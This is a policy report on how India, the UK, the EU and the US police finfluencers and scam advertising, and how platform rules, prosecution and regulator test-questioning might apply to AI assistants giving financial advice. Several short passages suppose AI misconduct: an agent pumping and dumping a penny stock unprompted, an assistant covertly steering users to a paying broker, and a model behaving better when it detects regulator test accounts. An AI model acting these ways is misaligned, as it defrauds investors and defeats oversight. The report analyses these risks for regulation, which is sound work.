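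The check takes an honest firm a few minutes, and it stops a fraudster posing as that firm because the code goes to the real one. But advertisements for general financial education may not need verification if they promote no particular product, so a trainer who gives share tips inside a course can still advertise it. The check also doesn't cover ordinary posts, and a finfluencer whose video about Tarn Foods spreads by itself has no reason to buy an advertisement.

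SEBI relies on removal to deal with ordinary posts. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects a platform from liability for what its users post, but section 79(3)(b) withdraws that protection if the platform ignores a government notice. India's Supreme Court decided in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) that only a court order or an official notification obliges a platform to act, so YouTube does not lose its protection by ignoring an investor's complaint. SEBI joined the authorities that can issue these notices in December 2025, according to JSA's *SEBI can now order removal of unlawful market-related content from digital space* (2025). Two months later the government cut the time platforms have to comply from 36 hours to three.

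SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, told an Indian news agency in March 2026 that the regulator had removed more than 120,000 misleading posts (Adoni, 2026, *India's Regulator Deletes 120,000 Social Media Posts from Unregulated Finfluencers*). Three weeks later, the finance ministry told parliament that SEBI had "escalated" 133,000 items to platforms by the end of February (reproduced in TaxGuru, 2026, *Misuse of Social Media Platform by Financial Influencers*). An escalation is a request, and the ministry did not say how many posts the platforms removed. If both figures are right, platforms complied with about nine in ten requests, but Pandey may have been describing requests as removals.

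By October, Pandey put the pace at 6,000 to 7,000 posts a month, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). No one has published how long the posts had been up or how many people had already seen them, which matters more than the number of posts.

It is also unclear how SEBI finds the posts. Free Press Journal's *Sudarshan AI Tool Enabled SEBI To Remove 1.2 Lakh Misleading Finfluencer Posts* (2026) credits an AI tool that tracks violations in audio, video and several languages. The ministry told parliament the same month that SEBI was "currently not using any AI tools" for this. At the end of October Pandey described the tool again, but said it "will help" through a five-stage check, according to The Indian Awaaz's *SEBI Steps Up Measures to Protect Investors from Online Financial Fraud* (2026). The tool may have been on trial the whole time. Without it, SEBI would mainly see what people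 report, and victims of a pump-and-dump tend to report it after the price has collapsed.

Fast removal also harms people who broke no law. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 a year earlier (Surya and Usmani, *Blocked, never told why*). These restrictions cover every subject, and the government attributes most recent takedowns to financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. The Software Freedom Law Centre, an Indian digital rights group, found that most of the content taken down after a wave of youth protests in 2026 was political. Some users received no explanation and had no way to appeal. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) traces many of the removals to section 79(3)(b), which also gives SEBI notices their force. A finfluencer who accurately accused a listed company of inflating its profits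 could lose the post in the same way.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 treats ordinary posts and paid advertisements separately. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess the risk of illegal content from users, including unauthorised investment promotions, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. The duties on fraudulent advertising go further by requiring platforms to prevent such advertisements from appearing, but they apply only to the largest services and have not yet taken effect.

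Ofcom, the communications regulator, had to decide which services were large enough for the advertising duties to apply. A legal challenge by the foundation behind Wikipedia delayed the decision by about a year, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*. Ofcom published its *Register of categorised services* in July 2026. The duties will cover eleven social platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and four search services. Telegram is not on the list, although finfluencers use it for trading signals.

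In its draft code, Ofcom proposes that these services check that advertisers work for the business they name, look for signs of fraud in each account, ban those who post fraudulent advertisements, and keep them from coming back. Anyone advertising financial services would have to be legally permitted to do so. A platform that offers advertisers an AI tool for making advertisements should test whether fraudsters can misuse it. Ofcom found that no major platform does all of this now.

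Ofcom closed its consultation on 2 October and expects to publish the final code by mid-2027. The Home Office and the Treasury backed the proposals on 1 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026). The maximum penalty is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The code would leave a large gap in its coverage of finfluencers. If Pellworth pays TikTok to show a video about its accounts, the advertising duties apply. If Pellworth pays a finfluencer to post the same video, TikTok receives no payment and the video counts as user content, although viewers see much the same thing. The FCA identified such sponsored posts as a loophole in its 2026 perimeter report, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

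Courses and general tips are even harder to regulate, because they usually break no law. In *Crackdown on finfluencers*, written for Which?, Lipson observes that policing them is largely left to the platforms, and takes the volume online as a sign that this isn't working. Chartered financial planner Robin Keyte reviewed eight examples for Which? and found misleading statements and factual errors, but a platform that removes only illegal content could lawfully leave most of that material up.

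### The EU's notices and refunds

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that stores users' content is not liable for it unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to act quickly. Anyone can give the service that knowledge by sending a notice. For example, a person who spots an unlawful share promotion on Instagram can send Meta a notice that explains why the post is illegal, gives its exact location, usually a web address, and normally includes the sender's name and email address. If the notice is clear enough for a careful company to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis, Meta is treated as knowing about it. Meta must decide promptly on the notice, and if it restricts the post, it must give the poster reasons and a way to complain. Many Indian users do not get this explanation and chance to complain.

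The act bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post. But services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their systems create, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In September 2025 the European Commission asked Apple, Google, Microsoft and Booking.com how they deal with financial scams. A month later it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for people to report illegal content.

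A platform that ignores a notice risks little if nobody sues. The EU's new payments rules, on which Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in November 2025, would make platforms liable in some cases. When a fraudster impersonates a customer's bank, the bank must refund the customer. If the fraud came through content that a platform had been told about and left up, the bank can recover the money from the platform. Advertisers of financial services will also have to show the largest platforms and search engines that they hold the right licence or don't need one. The deal includes a transition period of well over a year after formal adoption, so none of this could apply in 2026.

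Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund many victims of payment fraud, normally up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, and the platform where the victim met the fraudster pays nothing. Unlike most defrauded customers, banks have the staff to send notices and the money to sue. The refund does not cover someone who buys shares in Tarn Foods on a finfluencer's false promise, because that person has paid a real broker for real shares and no one impersonated a bank.

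### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Its exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court decided that the protection applies even after a service has been notified about the content. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

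Another appeals court applied this to posts about investments in 2007. Universal Communication Systems sued Lycos over anonymous posts that disparaged its shares on Raging Bull, a message board for investors. The company lost because telling a service about unlawful posts doesn't make them the service's own speech. A finfluencer's followers would face the same obstacle if they sued YouTube.

Victims of scam advertisements have recently found partial ways around Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of other people's content. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), Facebook users who had lost money to fraudulent advertisements sued Meta for negligence and breach of contract. A federal appeals court blocked the negligence claim but let the contract claim continue, because Meta had promised in its terms to act against such advertisements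 and its duty to keep that promise is separate from its role as a publisher. Because such claims depend on a platform's own terms, a platform could respond by promising less in them.

*Forrest v. Meta Platforms* (2024) may matter more. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued over advertisements that used his image to sell fake investments. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case because Forrest alleged that Meta's own advertising software had helped assemble what users saw. Under that theory, a platform loses legal protection to the extent that it creates the content, which bears directly on AI providers.

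### After a removal request

The best evidence on reappearance comes from a week of action by 17 regulators in April 2026. The FCA asked platforms to take down 120 accounts hosting illegal finfluencer content. It also found 1,267 illegal advertisements on Meta's platforms, which had reached at least 2.3 million UK accounts. 66% of the advertisements came from firms or people already on the FCA's public Warning List.

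Meta could have stopped about 840 of the advertisements by comparing its advertisers with the regulator's free Warning List. Like all the large platforms, it already has a policy that only authorised firms, or firms with an authorised firm's approval, may advertise financial services to UK consumers. The figure doesn't prove that banned accounts came back, because a name can be on the Warning List without any platform having removed it. Investigators looking for illegal advertisements may also search for known names first, which would raise the percentage that come from listed names. Even so, one week's search found hundreds of advertisements from names the regulator had already published.

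An earlier operation by regulators, in June 2025, led to more than 650 takedown requests and site removals, according to Finance Magnates' *The 66% Problem*. The 120 accounts are a different measure, so the two figures don't show a fall. Slow removal is also a problem. After a hearing on finfluencers, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked Meta why it had taken so long to act on an FCA request and how many days in total such posts had stayed online, according to CMS's *TSC* (2026).

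Platforms have a financial reason to be slow to act against scams. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged suspicious ones higher rates. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. Checks before publication, backed by large fines, look much more promising than more removal requests.

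### Whose words an assistant produces

All these protections are designed for posts written by someone other than the platform. When the AI assistant tells the 34-year-old to put £5,000 into Tarn Foods, no third party has written that advice.

Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that "another information content provider" supplied, and defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company therefore loses protection for content it helped to create. Supporters of protecting model output argue that a model learns from other people's writing and recombines it. Courts have protected search engines that automatically cut other people's pages into snippets, and an assistant's summary can look like a longer snippet. Courts have also protected services that offer neutral tools which users then use unlawfully,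 and an assistant's user chooses what to ask. Supporters also argue that providers might stop their assistants from discussing money at all if they could be sued over every answer.

The case against is simply that nobody else wrote the sentence about Tarn Foods. The training texts didn't contain it, and the user supplied only an age, a sum and a question. Section 230's congressional sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have both said they don't think it covers what generative AI produces. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, distinguishing a system that writes new content from one that picks and arranges what others wrote. A federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), treating even TikTok's selection of other people's videos as the company's own expression.

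The stronger argument is that a recommendation written for one user is the provider's own content. But much of what an assistant says about money combines its own content with other people's, and a court might treat the parts separately. In *Ben Ezra, Weinstein & Co. v. America Online* (2000), an appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL when it published wrong share prices from outside suppliers. An assistant that passes on a wrong price from a data feed is in a similar position. If it quotes a finfluencer's post and links to it, it resembles a search engine. If it summarises the post but leaves out the finfluencer's stake in the company, the omission is the assistant's own, and so, plainly, is a comment such as "this would suit someone your age".

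The leading cases against AI providers have so far not depended on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, finding that the journalist couldn't reasonably have read the output as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings, and that the host had shown neither fault nor damage. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot sued the company, which relied on the First Amendment. The judge declined to hold at that stage that the output was protected speech and allowed product liability claims to proceed. The family and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026.

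Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects.

Losing Section 230 protection would not make providers liable for every bad tip, because the user still needs a legal claim. The 34-year-old could lose the £5,000, show that Section 230 doesn't apply, and still recover nothing. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who nearly died after relying on a mushroom guide lost their case against its publisher because the court wouldn't treat the ideas in a book as a defective product. American courts are also generally reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, and the reasoning in *Walters*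 gives legal weight to warnings that many users have stopped reading.

### Assistants that search the web

The EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosts from liability for information "provided by a recipient of the service". That description covers a user's prompt and uploaded files, as well as a customised assistant that one user builds and publishes for others, but it doesn't cover the answers the provider's system generates. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement by its assistant, Grok, about the funding of the campaign group Campact. The court treated the statement as xAI's own.

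An assistant that searches the web may still count as a search engine. The Digital Services Act defines one as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". A recital in the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the binding rules, supports that reading with the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. The threshold for a very large search engine is 45 million, and the Commission began to examine whether to designate it as one. Designated services must assess their risks, undergo outside audits and give researchers access to data.

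That helps with some of the risks but does little about others. A designated provider would have to consider whether its assistant systematically sends people to fraudulent brokers. But the act's duties to respond to notices concern illegal content, and advice that ignores a user's age is usually bad but legal. The EU's updated Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for lost savings.

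In the UK, Ofcom has already classified ChatGPT Search as a large search service, which puts OpenAI under the future advertising duties. The entry in Ofcom's register covers only the search feature and the search content it presents, with no finding about the rest of the chatbot. A user wouldn't notice the difference if the assistant answered one question about Tarn Foods from memory and the next after a web search, in the same conversation and style, but only the second answer would be covered. The government announced in February 2026 that it would bring all AI chatbots under the duties on illegal content. Those duties also wouldn't cover advice that is wrong but legal.

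### From removing a post to changing a model

Suppose a regulator discovers that an assistant has told a user to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance when the limit is £20,000. Under the rules for platforms, the regulator would send a notice and the provider would delete the answer. But the answer has no public address for the regulator to cite. Only the user has read it, and they may have acted on it within the hour. Deleting it would protect no future readers, because no one else would have seen it, and would destroy the user's best evidence of what the assistant advised. The assistant may also repeat the mistake in different words when someone else asks.

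The provider can more usefully treat the wrong answer as a sign of a wider fault in the assistant. It would first ask the assistant the question in a few hundred wordings and measure how often the error appears. The quickest fix, which might take hours, is to add an instruction or a current table of allowances that the assistant must consult. Retraining takes longer but may also fix related errors. The provider would then repeat the test and check for side effects, such as the assistant refusing all questions about ISAs, which would make it worse for most people. Finally, it would search past conversations for the same mistake and contact the affected users.

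An AI provider can change its assistant's behavior centrally and quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and this changed the answers that hundreds of millions of people received.

A duty to reduce repeated errors would work differently from notice and removal. A single user's complaint would alert the provider to a possible error but would not make it liable. The provider would become liable if it had good evidence of a repeated error and didn't reduce it within a set time. A regulator could ask for the error rates before and after the fix. If the assistant gave the wrong allowance for 120 of 1,000 test questions in March and five in April, without refusing more often, the provider would have met its duty despite the remaining errors. The duty would require an acceptable error rate, which platform law rarely has to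 set because a post is either up or down.

Governments could also misuse a power to order changes to an AI model. When a government orders Instagram to restrict a post, the poster usually notices and can complain to a journalist. If a government told an AI provider to stop mentioning a listed company's debts, the answers would change for every user, and there would be no poster to object. India's experience suggests that officials who can have content removed quickly will use that power against more than fraud. Any power to order changes to a model should therefore require a public record of each request and allow the provider to contest it in court.

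Some of platforms' duties regarding advertisers could apply to AI assistants almost unchanged. An AI provider that sells advertisements can verify advertisers' licences, as Google does for SEBI. It could also check each firm the assistant is about to name against the FCA's Warning List, which goes beyond anything required of Meta. A social network would need to scan millions of posts to do this, whereas an assistant already has the firm's name in its draft answer.

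### When nobody can recall the model

Correcting the model works only where one company runs it. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, people keep their own copies, and a corrected version doesn't replace them. The error about the ISA allowance could circulate for years, as a banned video can after people save and repost it.

The business that operates an assistant should have a duty to correct the assistant's errors. Even if the business uses an open-weight model that another company trained, it can still add the current allowance or switch to a better version. The developer could reasonably be required to publish known faults so that operators learn of them.

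The ordinary rules for platforms become useful again for services that distribute AI models and apps. Websites that host model files uploaded by users can act on a notice that someone has tuned a model to promote a worthless crypto token, although copies will survive elsewhere. An anonymous share-tip app usually has to go through Apple's or Google's app store to reach phones. SEBI is already working with Google on verified badges that mark genuine apps on the Play Store, according to The Indian Awaaz. An app store that required proof of a licence from any app recommending shares would catch a good part of the business that no AI provider controls, but not a group that shares its tool through Telegram.

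The duty to verify advertisers carries over to AI assistants almost unchanged. Liability protection for hosts does not suit answers that the assistant writes itself, because the provider is their author. Removal after notice also fails for these answers, because the harm is done before anyone can complain. Where a company operates the model, a duty to find and correct repeated errors can replace both rules.

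## Prosecution and detection

Taking down a post does not punish its author, who can open another account the same day. Prosecutors can stop that person for longer, but they work slowly and charge very few people. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on whom regulators notice and what they can prove.

American prosecutors charged a group of share promoters with fraud, so they have to prove deception and intent. The case still had no trial date more than three years after the charges. The FCA charged British television personalities with promoting investments without authorisation, which is far simpler to prove. Those cases have produced convictions and very small fines.

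### Atlas Trading

In December 2022, US prosecutors charged eight people with securities fraud, the best known of whom are Edward Constantinescu and Perry Matlock. The prosecutors alleged a pump-and-dump in which the eight implied online that they were still holding shares they were secretly selling. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers’ Pump-and-Dump Appeal*, the defendants co-founded the forum Atlas Trading and had nearly 2 million followers between them. The forum is on the chat service Discord and has more than 250,000 members.

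Prosecutors put the profits at $114 million. The SEC filed a civil suit over the same conduct and put them at about $100 million. One defendant, Daniel Knight, pleaded guilty in March 2023, and the other seven deny the charges.

Prosecutors in a case like this must compare the defendants' public posts with their private trades. The defendants disputed both sets of records. Law360's *USA v. Constantinescu, et al* lists a request to punish prosecutors for exhibits that allegedly cherry-picked the evidence, and a claim that prosecutors had withheld material about "meme stock" trading. The dispute is understandable, because someone who trades the same share many times a day will almost always have made a sale close to an optimistic post.

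In March 2024, two weeks before the trial, Judge Andrew Hanen dismissed the 21-count indictment, so the evidence never reached a jury. Federal fraud law protects money and property, and the Supreme Court had decided in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that useful economic information is neither. Hanen concluded that the indictment accused the promoters only of depriving followers of the information that the promoters were selling. Dynamis, the law firm that won the dismissal, says prosecutors had to allege both lying and cheating.

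In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a case about a contractor who won public work by lying about a subcontractor, the Supreme Court held that a fraud is complete once a material lie makes someone hand over money, even if they get something of equal value in return. That holding undid the dismissal in *United States v. Constantinescu*. Engelhardt (2025) wrote for the appeals court that the indictment was sufficient because it described followers who handed over money because of misrepresentations. It did not matter that the followers received shares at the market price, or that the defendants said they had wanted to profit and not to hurt anyone.

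The case went back to Texas, where Hanen stepped aside and a new judge took over. According to *Case Status*, a page on the defendant Matlock's own website, no trial date had been set and no evidence had been tested as of April 2026. Matlock argues there that posts such as "holding" or "$10+ IMO" are opinions or remarks about the speaker's own trades, and that the indictment identifies no false statement about any company.

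A ban on praising a share and later selling it would criminalise many ordinary internet users. But followers who knew that a promoter was selling would surely hesitate to buy, and a false claim to be "holding" hides the sale from them. The appeals court did not have to decide whether the posts were false or important enough to count as fraud, because the defendants conceded for the appeal that the indictment adequately alleged deception. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says the ruling leaves courts unsure how to identify the "object" of a scheme. That could matter here, because a follower who buys on the open market may be buying from someone other than the promoter.

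Smaller cases have gone better for the authorities. In September 2025 a New York jury found Steven Gallagher, who promoted penny stocks on Twitter as "Alexander Delarge", liable to the SEC for fraud over all 31 stocks at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Penny Stock Promoter ‘Alexander Delarge’ Liable to SEC for Fraud* (2025). In what appears to be the same case, a judge refused a new trial over a $2.5 million scalping scheme in June 2026, as Konnath (2026) reported in *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial*. In a civil case like this, the SEC only has to show that fraud is more likely than not, but it can't send anyone to prison. Criminal courts jail finfluencers for more straightforward thefts. Kenneth Thom, a former broker who traded as "K Money", got two years for defrauding investors out of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Kelly (2026), in *Ex-indy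 rep turned phony finfluencer gets two years in prison*.

### The British influencers

In 2024 the FCA charged nine people over an Instagram account that offered tips on contracts for difference. The FCA has found that about 80% of customers lose money on these products. Nazir reports in *'Finfluencers' face FCA legal action over trading scheme* that the FCA alleged two of the nine ran the account without authorisation between 2018 and 2021, and that one of the two paid the other seven to promote it. Those seven were influencers, several of them from reality television programmes such as *Love Island*.

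A group of the influencers pleaded not guilty in July 2024, as Gemmell (2024) reported in *Love Island stars prove they’re all about the content*. By February 2026 all seven defendants had pleaded guilty to one count each. According to the FCA's *Influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions*, Lauren Goodger received the largest fine, £3,750, four others were fined between £600 and £974, and the remaining two received discharges instead of fines. All seven also had to pay costs.

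The fines totalled £7,082. The people fined had 4.5 million followers between them, and the offence carries up to two years in prison. Lewis Silkin found the fines surprisingly small.

These convictions were easier to secure than anything in the Atlas Trading case because prosecutors only had to show that the influencers had broken section 21, the rule against promoting investments without an authorised firm's approval. They did not have to prove a lie, a loss or an intention to deceive. A defendant is not guilty if they show that they reasonably believed an authorised firm had approved the promotion, or that they took every reasonable precaution. Otherwise, an Instagram post, a record of payment and a search of the FCA's register provide most of the evidence needed.

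The FCA has since brought similar cases. Aaron Chalmers of the reality show *Geordie Shore* pleaded guilty in the spring of 2026 to promoting an unauthorised currency scheme to more than two million followers, and was fined £3,072 in November (Coleman, 2026, *Aaron Chalmers Fined £3,072 for Illegal FX Promotion*). The finfluencer Jason Agbodza was sentenced at about the same time (Professional Adviser, 2026, *Geordie Shore star and finfluencer sentenced for promoting high-risk investments*).

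Even simple cases are slow and expensive. The FCA spent almost £250,000 on two operations against finfluencers between July 2023 and July 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *Cost of FCA action over illegal finfluencer promotions hits almost £250,000* (2026), which draws on a freedom of information request. That is about £35 for every £1 of fines, though the second operation had barely reached the courts and one person in the first was still awaiting trial. A defendant in a separate case pleaded not guilty in July 2026 and is due to be tried on 12 June 2028, according to the FCA's *Trial date set for individual charged with illegal promotions* (2026).

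The influencers pleaded guilty roughly five years after the alleged scheme ended. An AI provider would have replaced its model many times in that period, so a prosecution on this timetable would concern a system no longer in use.

### Joint weeks of action

The FCA has also led two joint operations with regulators abroad, which began on 2 June 2025 (FCA, 2025) and 20 April 2026. Apart from the number of regulators, the published counts cover only what the FCA did in the UK.

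| | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators taking part | 9 | 17 |
| Public warnings | 50 | 34 new and 14 updated |
| Letters to individuals | 7 | 4 |
| Criminal steps | 3 arrests, and proceedings authorised against 3 people | Chalmers's guilty plea, and proceedings begun against 2 more people |
| Removal requests | More than 650 | 120 accounts |

India's SEBI joined for the second week. No American regulator is listed as a participant in either week. The three people the FCA prosecuted after the first week all pleaded not guilty.

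These numbers measure effort and are weak evidence of whether followers lost less money. They are also small relative to the problem. Australia's regulator, which joined both weeks, took down 11,964 phishing and scam websites in 2025 and warned that AI was "supercharging" online scams, according to FStech's *Global regulators crack down on finfluencers in week of action*. A week of action is probably most useful for publicity and for getting regulators to share names when a finfluencer in one country has followers in another.

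Regulators also depend on tip-offs. According to Lipson, Which? reviewed a number of finfluencers and reported one of them to the FCA for promoting a particular product without authorisation. The post was public, so anyone could have reported it.

### What an investigator could prove about an AI assistant

The assistant's advice to the 34-year-old to put £5,000 into Tarn Foods was private, so no scraping tool or consumer group will find it. If the user complains, the evidence may be better than in a finfluencer case. Unless someone has deleted the conversation, the user and the provider may both have the exact words, the time and the question that prompted the advice. A court could then read the whole exchange, whereas Matlock's lawyers can argue about what followers understood by "holding".

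Intent is harder to prove, because prosecutors would have to find it among the provider's staff. Suppose a provider promises the public that nobody can pay to influence its answers, while instructing the assistant in writing to steer nervous beginners to Pellworth for £50 an account. That starts to resemble the Atlas Trading allegations, because a false statement leads people to hand over money.

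The user's money would go to Pellworth, not the provider, but under Engelhardt's opinion a victim's loss need not mirror the defendant's gain. The parties could dispute whether the promise mattered enough to users, as they can in Texas.

In the ordinary case, the assistant gets something wrong without anyone having lied. The British offence does not depend on intent, but it probably exempts a reply written for one person. The regulator's problem with these errors is finding them, and it has a way to do this that it never had with finfluencers.

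### Test questioning

A regulator can ask an AI assistant questions and grade the answers. It needs no new legal power, since anyone can open an account. The method resembles mystery shopping, in which an inspector poses as a customer, except that a computer can ask thousands of questions overnight.

Suppose that 1% of an assistant's answers to money questions are harmful and that the tests are independent. The chance that *n* questions all get harmless answers is then 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester needs 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which requires at least 299 questions.

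| Share of answers that are harmful | Questions for a 95% chance of seeing one | Questions for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For rare errors, dividing three by the harmful share gives nearly the same 95% figure.

A tester who sees no harmful answer in 299 questions can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but it could easily be 0.1%. At that rate, the tester would have had about a one in four chance of seeing any harmful answers. If the 200 million people a month who take money questions to ChatGPT asked one question each, 200,000 of them would get a harmful answer.

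Finding one harmful answer also takes far fewer questions than measuring how common harmful answers are. If 30 of 3,000 answers are harmful, the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%. The tester would need about 2,300 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that an update had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%. That would still cost a regulator little with an automatic marker, but the marker makes mistakes too. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it will raise 99 false alarms among 10,000 answers that include 100 harmful ones, so someone who understands pensions has to read every answer it flags.

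#### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation works only if the test questions resemble what people really ask. Suppose that every harmful answer concerns pension transfers, which make up a small share of real conversations. A tester who asks only about shares and budgeting will find nothing, whether they write 299 questions or 30,000. The tester can't fix this alone, because only the provider knows what its users ask. The provider could supply a breakdown of money questions by subject, without users' names, and the regulator could then test each risky subject with its own 299 questions.

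The test questions also need to be independent of one another. Asking an assistant about the ISA allowance in 299 wordings tests its knowledge of ISAs well, but reveals very little about its knowledge of mortgages. Single questions also miss errors that build up over a long conversation, such as when a user mentions a large debt early on and the assistant fails to account for it when recommending a fund later.

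Each result also applies only to the version tested, so the regulator has to rerun the test after each update. A weekly automatic run would catch updates that the provider didn't announce.

The last difficulty is that users don't all get the same assistant. Free users may get a weaker model than subscribers. An assistant that remembers a user's goals or reads their bank accounts will answer differently from one that has no information about the user, and a regulator's new account has no history. Testers can partly get round this by inventing customers with a history. *Same Person, Different Advice* did a simpler version of this with invented client profiles. Testers should also use ordinary consumer accounts, because a provider that knew which accounts belonged to the regulator could make its assistant behave better on them. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which contained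 software that recognised an emissions test and made them run more cleanly during it.

### Incident reporting

Reports from users can show testers where to look. In the Atlas Trading case, the Department of Justice's *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al* invites victims to list each trade, with the share, the time, the price, the number bought or sold, and their estimated gain or loss. These details let an investigator match a loss to a post. A form for AI assistants could ask for a copy of the conversation, its date, the assistant used, and what the user did next. If ten people report that an assistant gave the same wrong tax charge for a pension withdrawal, the regulator knows to focus its next test questions on that topic.

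But users can only report advice that they know was wrong. Providers see far more, so it makes sense to require reports from them too. Existing duties to report AI incidents cover other dangers. The EU's AI Act requires reports for high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not investment advice. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, mainly covers deaths, injuries and loss of control over a model.

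A modest financial version might require a provider to report whenever it finds that its assistant has made the same error in answers to more than 100 people, if that error could cost any of them over £1,000. The report would state the error, how long it lasted, how many people received it, and how the provider had corrected it.

Error reporting risks punishing honest companies, because a company that tests hard will find and report more errors than one that doesn't look. The regulator should therefore penalise hiding an error more heavily than making one, and avoid ranking providers by the number of reports. It can check providers' reports by putting its own test questions to their assistants. If 40 of 1,000 test answers contain a serious error and the provider has reported nothing, the provider either didn't look for errors or didn't report the ones it found.

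### People who run finfluencer accounts with AI

Prosecution works much as before when a person uses AI to deceive investors, because there is somebody to charge. In November 2026 a federal judge sent a Florida man to prison for using AI cloning software to impersonate a popular streamer (Phillips, 2026, *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*). The victims, who had created a memecoin, a crypto token built around a joke, paid more than $250,000 for an endorsement the streamer never agreed to. The technology was new, but the case depended only on a false identity, a payment and a person who received it.

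Computer-generated finfluencers may make it harder to find the person responsible. Millions of people could recognise the influencers whom the FCA prosecuted, but a computer-generated face and voice would not show viewers who runs the channel. One operator could run fifty such channels, each with a different presenter. Investigators would have to start by tracing payments, for example through the referral link under the video or the account that paid for the advertisement.

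AI can also give prosecutors better evidence than they had before. If a promoter asked an assistant for 50 posts saying "still holding Tarn Foods" an hour after selling the last of the shares, the request and the trading record together would come close to proving intent. Prosecutors in Texas have yet to prove intent against the seven men who deny it. The provider would have the request on file unless the promoter ran an open-weight model at home.

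A harder case is an AI agent that has access to a brokerage account and a social media account and is told to make as much money as it can. It might buy a penny stock, praise it and sell, without its owner asking it to. The owner could say, perhaps truthfully, that they never meant to deceive anyone. An offence that doesn't depend on intent, such as the British one, could still apply to the owner if the posts amounted to unauthorised promotions. A fraud charge would probably need evidence that the owner knew what the agent was doing and let it continue.

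Prosecution works the same way for people who use AI to defraud investors and for providers whose staff knowingly deceive users. It does not suit ordinary wrong answers, because they involve no intent to deceive. Detection has to change because regulators no longer have public posts to scan. They can instead question an assistant as often as they like, and they would learn much more if providers had to report their own errors and disclose what people ask.
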